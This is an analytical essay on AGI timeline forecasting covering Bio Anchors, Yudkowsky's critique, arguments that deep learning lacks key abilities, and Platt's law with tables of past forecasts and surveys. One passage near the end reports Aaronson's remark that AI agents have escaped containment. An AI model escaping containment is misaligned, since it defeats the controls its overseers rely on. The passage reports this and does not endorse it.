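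Unlike most physical quantities, compute can also sometimes substitute for knowledge. With enough compute, a program could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, without understanding strategy. The size of a ship can't replace knowledge in this way. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts spaceships for the year when ships become as big as the Moon. The prediction fails because making ships bigger doesn't make up for not knowing about rockets.

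These replies justify measuring progress in FLOP, but not using the brain to set the target. Cotra supported that choice by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as solar panels with leaves. Alexander notes that the gaps in these comparisons span five orders of magnitude, and that the gap for solar power has changed by several orders within a few decades.

A sympathetic commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky's December 2025 post, calls compute-based forecasting the worst method except for all the others people have tried, and worries that the key claim rests on a single eight-page document. That claim is that the gap between nature and engineering is roughly constant across fields. It would be more credible if someone fixed the measurements in advance, added many more inventions, and checked whether the gaps also lined up in 1950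 or 2000. Until then, the energy comparison succeeds as an argument against using the anchors as central estimates. It doesn't affect forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's, which take their requirement from benchmarks.

### A requirement that falls

Yudkowsky thought the anchors tell us little, but he also thought Cotra's dates were too late, partly because knowledge is rarely lost. When people invent a better method, they don't forget gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The cost of the cheapest known way to build AGI can therefore only fall.

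In the dialogue, the imagined Open Philanthropy objects that Moravec's estimate was too low because it left out the compute needed for training, and asks why we should expect the next estimate to be too high. R itself falls as knowledge grows, but an estimate of R can rise when someone notices a need for compute that everyone had missed. Yudkowsky grants that the objection has some merit. He still holds that the biological estimate is very little evidence about the date, and that 2050 looks late on his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on that estimate.

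Cotra's model already assumed that the compute requirement would fall over time. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, it assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was around 200% a year. At those rates, the compute needed for a given result halved in under eight months, rather than the roughly two and a half years Cotra expected. Yudkowsky had written that even a small change of method would make the calculation obsolete if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. The requirement did fall that fast, although forecasters could follow the decline on a graph.

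Yudkowsky's other reason is that researchers look for bargains. They won't wait until they can afford ten trillion training updates on a model with 300 trillion parameters if there is a cheaper way to reach the same goal. So if AGI arrives in 2040, he expects it to come by a route that the forecaster doesn't know about. If it arrives in 2025 by a known route, the forecast was wrong anyway. (This last step is a bit unfair to a probability distribution, which can give an early date a low chance without ruling it out.)

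Karnofsky replied that the report never assumes AI developers will follow the route in its calculation. Cotra discussed other routes in one section, using reasoning similar to that behind Karnofsky's bound. Cotra expected the model to put too much probability on the next few years, when data or testing might not be ready, and too little on the distant future, when an entirely different method would probably exist. These points answer the charge that Cotra forgot about new methods, though whether they make the result an upper bound is a separate dispute. They are a weaker answer to the complaint that the median was too late, because Cotra still kept the result as a central estimate.

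Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. Methods may have changed more often in earlier decades because they weren't working very well. On this view, researchers looking for the easiest route may keep improving deep learning, as they mostly have so far.

### Between evolution and one brain

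Yudkowsky suggests that readers who insist on biological anchors use two of them and watch the requirement move from one to the other. The higher anchor is the computation needed to evolve brains from scratch, which he puts at 10^43 operations. The lower anchor is the computation needed to run a single brain. In 1960, perhaps, people knew so little that their best plan with an unlimited computer would have been to evolve programs until some were intelligent. Gradient descent finds good programs far more efficiently, so by 2020 the requirement had fallen about ten orders of magnitude towards the lower anchor. Yudkowsky expects it to keep falling.

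Taken literally, Yudkowsky's illustration comes close to the model it was meant to correct. A fall of ten orders of magnitude in 60 years means that the requirement halves about every 1.8 years. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years for most anchors. The rate measured since 2020 is nearly three times as fast as Yudkowsky's.

He would reject this use of the numbers. He calls the whole device a clever argument for people who won't give up a bad habit and advises against using it to estimate a date, so it gives only a direction.

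The compute needed to reach AGI can fall as knowledge grows, even while the compute people use for AI rises. That rise is the basis of a historical objection. The AI methods in use need much more compute than hand-written chess programs did, and Yudkowsky agrees that deep learning uses more computation to reduce the knowledge it needs. But the chess programs of 1988 used little compute because they did very little, and no known way of scaling them up would have led to AGI with a similar amount of compute.

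It's less clear where the movement stops. Yudkowsky doesn't think one brain is the limit, partly because chips can do far more sequential steps than neurons can. He prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer. Jacob Cannell, another commenter on the essay, thinks the brain is close to the physical limits on efficient computation. But his view on forecasting is similar to Yudkowsky's, because he thinks that if hardware roughly matches the brain, most of the remaining uncertainty is about algorithms.

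### How the essay's predictions fared

Yudkowsky made a few hedged guesses about the nearer future. The most specific was about scaling the exact GPT design up to Cotra's brain-sized model. He mostly suspected that its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what one might expect of a GPT-4, which didn't exist yet.

Nobody has run that experiment, since it would need a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters. But the levelling-off should have begun to show by now, and it hasn't. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller runs. Models without reasoning training kept improving on Epoch AI's index after GPT-4, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster in 2026 than before. The guess about where the ceiling was therefore looks wrong, though some of this progress comes from better data and methods, so the unchanged recipe of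 2020 might still have hit a ceiling further out.

Yudkowsky also doubted that mixture-of-experts models would succeed. These networks use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need less compute to train and run. They have since become a standard design. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. This shouldn't count heavily against Yudkowsky, who said he wouldn't have drawn attention to the technique if he had thought it promising. He used it as an example of a small shift within deep learning, and he did expect shifts of that size.

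Whether a larger shift has happened depends on how one counts reasoning models. Astral Codex Ten treats their arrival in 2024 as a visible kink in the trend, but too small to be the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that it was that kind of upheaval, because developers could now get better answers by letting a model think for longer as well as by training a bigger one. It says GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations were a hundredfold apart. A commenter on the post replies that extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace the many orders of magnitude that came from larger training runs.

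Both sides have a point, because Yudkowsky used the term "paradigm shift" loosely. Reasoning models changed how capability depends on training compute, and they are at least as big a change as the mixture-of-experts improvements he was willing to count. But they are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and he guaranteed only that superintelligent systems would replace that method, without saying when.

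He predicted that deep learning as a whole might remain the leading method until the end of the world, but only if the end came before 2030, too soon for anyone to develop something better. (Elsewhere in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he gives the cutoff as about 2040, followed by three question marks.) Deep learning is still the leading method in 2026, so the prediction has not yet had a real test. It would fail if AGI arrived well after those dates and deep learning were still dominant.

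Yudkowsky's reasoning has held up better than the individual guesses. He argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before 2050, so Cotra's median was probably too late. Most forecasters now agree that it was, and deep learning does seem to be succeeding quickly. But Yudkowsky refused to name a year and said only that he acted as though his median fell well before 2050, so we can credit him with identifying the direction of Cotra's error but not with a more accurate date.

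His practical advice was to plan on no more than two years' warning. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines became widespread after the first reasoning models, fell out of favour in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026, when many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right about 2027, that last shift came one to two years before the event they forecast.

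## The case that current methods lack something scale cannot supply

Yudkowsky expected researchers to find something better than deep learning but didn't say what it would be. Other critics name a specific ability that people have and present AI systems lack, and argue that training a bigger model in the same way won't produce it. If they are right, no amount of compute will be enough until somebody has the missing idea, and a compute-based forecast gives only the date when the hardware will be ready.

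### What the critics think is missing

Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued for general methods that scale with computation, doubts language models because of the data they learn from. They learn by imitating what people have written, which he sees as one more way of building in human knowledge. In a 2025 interview he argued that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world, and that a system without a goal can't tell a better action from a worse one. He wants an agent that acts, sees what happens, receives a reward and keeps learning for as long as it runs.

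In July 2026 Sutton left the game programmer John Carmack's AI company to found Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. His proposed design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its situation, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns a skill (an "option") for doing so. It also learns where each skill leads, so it can plan in large steps instead of single movements. According to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton admitted that nobody can build this yet and that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

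Sutton's model of a successful learner is an infant, who plays with a toy until there is nothing more to learn from it and then moves on. In 金's (2026) interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he suggested that an agent could measure its own learning progress and treat it as a reward. Oak Lab's target, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts. Sutton estimates that today's language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

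Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton in 2025, had reached a related view by trying to get language models to do his office work. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that they scored about 5 out of 10 at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and that they didn't improve with practice as an employee would. Users could only rewrite the instructions, which Patel compared to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. His test was whether an AI video editor could, after six months, understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would, and he gave even odds of that by 2032.

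Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to start AMI Labs and calls large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun thinks they lack a world model, meaning a system that predicts how the physical world will change in response to an action. In AMI's approach, an encoder f turns what a camera sees, x, into a compact description, and a predictor g takes that description together with an action a. Training reduces the error

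‖g(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖

where x′ is what the camera sees next. Because the system predicts descriptions instead of pixels, it doesn't have to guess how every leaf on a tree will move. To plan, it can try out sequences of actions inside the model and choose the one that ends closest to its goal.

LeCun's test is whether robots can do unfamiliar chores. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that AI can prove theorems, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old manages without training. Two days later, an AMI researcher proposed combining world models with faster systems that choose a robot's movements, and cited research with a 70% success rate, according to *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026).

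The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods lack symbolic structure: variables, rules that hold for every value of a variable, and records that keep individuals apart. A network that has learned addition from examples may fail on longer numbers, whereas a program that contains the rule won't. Marcus wants hybrids of the two. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list includes mastering a new video game within hours and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The tasks test performance regardless of method, so a hybrid could pass all ten without contradicting Marcus's theory.

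François Chollet, Ilya Sutskever and Steven Byrnes all base their arguments on how little experience people need to learn. Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score on a practised task shows skill but not intelligence. He thinks current methods cannot assemble a new program on the spot from familiar parts, and expects to add this ability by combining neural networks with program search. He would accept that AGI had arrived when nobody could find tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

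Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform AI. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, but didn't say how he would build one. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that his company had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and hadn't shown a product. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it had also secured new Nvidia hardware, so even a research-first company seeks large amounts of compute.

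Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. People with much the same brains as their distant ancestors invented farming, mathematics and industry with no one to copy from, and Byrnes thinks current AI methods lack this ability to open up new fields. He also expects the algorithm to need little hardware once someone finds it, so he thinks growth in compute has almost no bearing on when transformative AI will arrive.

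Some of this group's best support comes from a calculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay. Greenblatt put a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon. A model could then use over 3,000 times the computation of a human life and still be worse at picking up a new job, which suggests that it lacks something other than compute. The comparison may be unfair, since people inherit a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from nothing. Greenblatt himself thinks the difference is one of degree. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving in both respects.

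### A breakthrough as a waiting time

To put a missing idea into a forecast, treat its discovery as an event with some chance p of happening each year. The chance that someone has found it within n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and transformative AI becomes possible in the later of two years,

T = max(T_compute, T_idea)

Suppose that p is 5% or 15%:

| Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median wait |
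|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 13.5 years |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% | 4.3 years |

These rates roughly cover the guesses above. A median wait of 20 years corresponds to 3.4% a year, and a median of 5 years to 13%.

Suppose the search starts at the beginning of 2027 and enough compute will be available by 2030. A forecast based on compute alone would put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 100%. If an idea is also missing, the chance would be 19% if the probability of finding it is 5% a year, and 48% if it is 15%. Having the hardware by 2028 wouldn't change either figure, because the idea would still have to be found. The median date would be 2040 at the lower rate and 2031 at the higher one.

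Most people aren't sure whether an idea is missing. Someone who gives even odds that one is, and assumes the 5% rate in that case, should put the chance by 2030 at 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 19%, or about 59%. In this example, the forecast depends more on whether an idea is missing than on any plausible correction to the compute trend.

The number of missing ideas also matters. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. On this view, AGI can't arrive until the last of them is solved. If researchers pursue all six at once and each has an independent 15% chance of being solved each year, the median wait for all six is 13.6 years, almost the same as for a single idea with a 5% chance each year. But the six probably aren't independent.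 A method that learned from far less data might well generalize better too, which would shorten the wait.

The weak point is p, because nobody has a record of comparable discoveries to estimate it from, and it may not stay constant. In 2025 Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because training compute couldn't keep growing more than fourfold a year and researchers would have used up the easier improvements in method. So in his version compute does affect the wait, because it limits how much researchers can try. Turning an idea into a product also takes time. Patel noted that two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, even though the basic recipe looks simple in retrospect.

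### How the announced barriers fell

Critics who make this case have been naming barriers for years, so we can check what happened to those barriers. The main cause listed in the last column is a judgement, since developers seldom publish enough to separate the causes cleanly.

| Barrier | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics that texts don't spell out (LeCun, 2022) | Chatbots soon answered his example correctly | Scale, with training to follow instructions |
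| Errors that pile up in long answers (LeCun, 2023) | Models now work at length and correct themselves | New training method |
| Puzzles with a new rule each time (Chollet, 2019) | From 5% to 76% within 2024 | New training method |
| Reliable arithmetic (Marcus and others) | Models reason step by step or run code | Training method and an added component |
| New discoveries from existing knowledge (Patel, 2023) | Proofs of famous open problems in 2026 | Probably training on checkable problems |
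| Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3, 2026) | From under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, or 100% on an adapted setup | Unclear, with help from the setup |
| Learning on the job (Patel, 2025) | Still standing | |
| Unfamiliar household chores (LeCun) | Still standing | |

LeCun's example in 2022 was an object on a table. Push the table and the object moves with it, which he thought no text bothered to explain, so that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. His later argument was mathematical. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

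(1 − e)^n

If each token had a 1% chance of error, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, so their accuracy doesn't fall this way as answers get longer.

Chollet's first benchmark separates the effects of scale and method better than most. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, after training compute had grown perhaps a hundredfold. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, then scored 76% in December 2024. Giving o3 172 times as much compute for each puzzle raised this only to 88%. o3 had been trained on the public examples, which probably helped. Chollet was right that scaling up existing methods wouldn't be enough, but the improvement came from within deep learning and didn't use the kind of program search he was working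 on.

ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be harder to prepare for. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 30-point gap suggests that some of the missing ability lay in the software around the model. Neither score shows how much the model practiced on similar games during training, which is the main question under Chollet's definition.

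Mathematics advanced just as fast. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software, but says that in other fields AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

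Marcus can cite part of the record in his favor. He argued in 2025 that models that call a code interpreter are already hybrids of neural and symbolic systems, and a proof checker is also a symbolic program. But developers added such tools to ordinary neural networks with little of the redesign he had called for.

So only one of the six barriers fell mainly because of scale. That supports the critics' objection to forecasts that extrapolate compute while holding methods fixed. It is much weaker evidence for a long wait, because the new methods arrived within a few years and came from people already working on language models. If an advance the size of reasoning training counts as a breakthrough, a 15% chance of one each year looks more realistic than 5%. The barriers that fell are also an unrepresentative sample, because developers can most easily train for abilities that someone has turned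 into a test.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago, sceptics said they would be alarmed if AI agents escaped containment or AI solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson accuses many sceptics of simply naming the next thing AI can't do. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a similar pattern, in which people expect the world to change when AI beats a certain test, but the effect is modest when it does. Millidge thinks this is unlikely to continue until 2036, but considers it the most plausible technical reason that AI might not have transformed the world by then.

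### Patel's change of mind

Patel held to the missing-ability view for some time. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that AI companies were paying to build practice environments for one office skill after another. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job, this work was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not imminent. He expected companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026 but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

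On 13 November 2026 Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's results in mathematics persuaded him. He had once asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to discover anything. Within a few years, models were doing that to prove hard theorems.

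The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He also thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. A list of settled conjectures is worth little to mathematicians without understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that gives measurably better results. Patel adds that researchers had the main ingredients of the transformer about two years before they combined them in 2017.

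Patel still doesn't expect scale to supply the missing ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he has changed his estimate of p. He now expects AI to do the searching, and to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. In June 2025, an *AI 2027* author had similarly argued to him that an advance that feels as if it belongs in 2032 might arrive within months once AI takes over AI research. Whether AI can do this is disputed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

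### What still counts for the sceptics

Learning on the job remains the clearest gap, though developers have worked around it with notes. In a sponsor's message in September 2026, Patel described an AI assistant that uses a file of his preferences to suggest clips from his interviews. The file is similar to the written notes in his saxophone analogy, and it evidently works better for choosing clips than he expected. But an advertisement is weak evidence, and two months later Patel still denied that a model could do the editor's whole job.

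John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has a related worry about judgement. He says each new model looks like AGI at first but begins to feel dumb after about a month, and research still gets stuck where models judge badly or can't check their own work. In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten asked how far today's method is from the best learner a chip could run. If it is far off, a huge number of slightly superhuman researchers might still be working with a poor method.

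Physical skill is the other large gap, and there will soon be a fairly clear test of whether AI can close it. Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, expects robots to fold laundry and do similar simple tasks at roughly human speed in 2027, according to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He also expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, which would meet one of the conditions in Marcus's bet. LeCun wants a robot that can do chores it has never practised, so folding laundry alone would not satisfy him.

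It's also possible that these gaps are real but won't delay transformative AI by much. Patel thought in 2025 that if progress stopped, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because it couldn't learn a job by doing it. An OpenAI researcher concedes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially once training ends, but still expects their power to affect the world to keep growing rapidly. The two disagree about how much of the economy depends on the kind of learning that models lack. Benchmarks provide little evidence about that, and sales of AI labour in jobs that take months to learn would be better evidence.

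## The argument that AGI is always forecast a few decades away

A sceptic can also doubt compute-based forecasts without any view about what AI lacks, by comparing the dates forecasters have given over the years. Cotra's 2020 report had a median forecast of 2050. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky points out that this exactly fits Platt's law, the rule that forecasters always put strong AI (an older term for roughly what people now call AGI) thirty years ahead.

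The law is named after Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer and journalist, but his recorded remark is weaker than the law. It comes from a speech that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and mentioned Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Platt was complaining about how long people had been making such claims, and did not say that every forecast is thirty years out. Vinge responded by being more precise, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

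### What a fixed gap would show

If D(t) is the date that people forecast in year t, Platt's law says

D(t) = t + 30

and the date recedes by a year every year. If this held for every method, the method couldn't be what produces the date. Forecasters would be choosing an interval that sounds reasonable, and their calculations would only rationalise it. Yudkowsky suspects this of Bio Anchors. When the imagined Open Philanthropy in his dialogue mentions its assumed rate of algorithmic progress, he replies that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter got the model to thirty years so exactly.

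A method that measures something real should keep giving roughly the same arrival year, so the predicted wait should shrink as time passes. The imagined Open Philanthropy says Cotra's method does this, because it would also have given a date around 2050 if someone had applied it in earlier years. But anyone who applies a method to the past already knows what happened next, and Yudkowsky doubts that people at the time would have picked out the right trends. Forecasts published at the time were made without that hindsight.

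### Forecasts based on the brain

Moravec started making such forecasts in the 1970s, while he was a student at Stanford's AI laboratory. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec found the laboratory's computer far too slow even for his work on robot vision. He estimated that matching the brain would take about a million times more power, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

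He later made a more careful estimate, which he explains in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects about 10 million edges and movements a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take

10^7 × 10^2 × 10^5 = 10^14

instructions per second. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16.

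The dates varied too. Moravec lists several of his own forecasts in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). In a 1978 article, he thought a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. Later versions of the article gave twenty years, and both *Mind Children* (1988) and the 1998 book gave forty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033 in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that people couldn't tell its conversation from a human's. Cotra revised her median to 2040 in a 2022 update.

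| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | What the date refers to | Date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | humanlike machine, given a crash programme | 1988 | 10 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | human equivalence | 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge, 1993 | no single figure | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | humanlike competence in a $1,000 computer | 2038 | 40 |
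| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | superhuman AI | by 2033 | up to 35 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 | 2023 | 22 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | passing the Turing test | 2029 | 24 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^15 | transformative AI (median) | 2050 | 30 |
| Cotra, 2022 | no new estimate | transformative AI (median) | 2040 | 18 |

Only Cotra's first median is exactly thirty years away, although Vinge's headline phrase also fits. Yudkowsky's own forecast was 21 years. In 1999, as a teenager, he thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself into superintelligence.

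The gap also depends on which of a forecaster's dates you pick. In 2005 Kurzweil told an interviewer that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by around 2020, according to Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005). *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book of the same year, puts this at about 2023. The book also dates the "singularity", when machine intelligence profoundly transforms human capability, to 2045. With his date for the Turing test included, the gaps are 15, 18, 24 and 40 years. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity should wait until the 2040s, since by Kurzweil's figures, from the early 2030s the world would add as much computing power each year as all living human brains have.

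### What Moravec predicted

The 2010 date in Yudkowsky's dialogue was only Moravec's date for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that Moravec dated cheap hardware to the 2020s and saw it only as a precondition, after which serious research could begin. Shulman also thought the dialogue treated Moravec unfairly. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have updated his argument by 1998, after ten more years had made his earlier prediction look less likely.

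That reply doesn't explain the later dates, because Moravec had already published them in 1988. *Mind Children* opens by saying that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, as Kirkus Reviews quoted at the time. By the mid-1980s, Moravec had stopped expecting anyone to build a supercomputer for AI. In his 1998 paper, he asked why anybody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones are available. So 2010 was his date for hardware that he didn't expect AI researchers to get. That date was only 22 years ahead, so it wouldn't support Platt's law anyway. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

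Still, Moravec's date for humanlike machines did slip, from 1988 in his 1978 forecast to 2038 in his 1998 one. His reasons were that the crash programme never happened and that the computers most AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because falling prices gave them cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

Some of the other adjustments look more suspicious. From 1988 to 1998, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold and his target price for matching it fell from $10,000 to $1,000, yet his date for the hardware stayed near 2030. He said that the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 200 times Moravec's, but he also assumed that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so his hardware date still fell in the 2020s.

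These hardware forecasts were specific enough to check. In October 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card that performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Allowing for inflation since 1998, that is very close to what Moravec expected $1,000 to buy by 2030. Kurzweil's target for 2023 was too high by a factor of several hundred, at least at the precision used for the RTX 4090 figure. Moravec's hardware date therefore did not move later as it approached, as we would expect if his forecast was based on a real trend. His mistake was about how people would use expensive computers, since AI companies now spend billions of dollars on them.

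### Larger collections of forecasts

A few famous forecasts can't establish a law, because whoever compiles the list can choose the ones that fit. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Both experts and non-experts most often chose dates 15 to 25 years ahead. This is the best-known evidence for something like Platt's law, although the interval is shorter than thirty years and contained only about a third of the predictions. They found no support for a related idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

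Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would suggest that AI researchers know nothing useful about the date. But *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that one clue was that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction doesn't affect the clustering of predicted dates.

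AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, also cleaned and reanalysed the dataset. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions of years remaining until the predicted date. This supports the sceptic, because later forecasts should have given shorter gaps if the earlier forecasters had been tracking a fixed date. However, the dataset has very few early entries. Six predictions from before 1980 were probably more optimistic than later ones. But Donald Michie's survey of 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, which the dataset seems to count as a single prediction, found that most didn't expect human-level machines for at least four decades.

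People who make public predictions also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Someone who thinks AI is 150 years away has little reason to write a book about it, so published forecasts may cluster a few decades ahead even if most researchers disagree. Surveys avoid some of this selection. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran another in 2019, and AI Impacts has published three. The table gives each survey's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

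| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys define the milestone differently. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, Zhang and colleagues about machines that could do at least 90% of economically relevant tasks, and AI Impacts about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These differences may explain part of the jump between 2013 and 2016. The three AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare, and they don't fit Platt's law. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date moved one year earlier, whereas under Platt's law it would have moved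 later, to 2067.

But the surveys don't show that researchers know the date either. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same milestone. In 2023 the median answer to that question was 2116, 69 years later than the median answer to the other. Answers that depend so much on the wording can't be very good evidence of when AGI will arrive, even if they don't consistently put it thirty years away.

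### When an honest forecaster would keep saying thirty years

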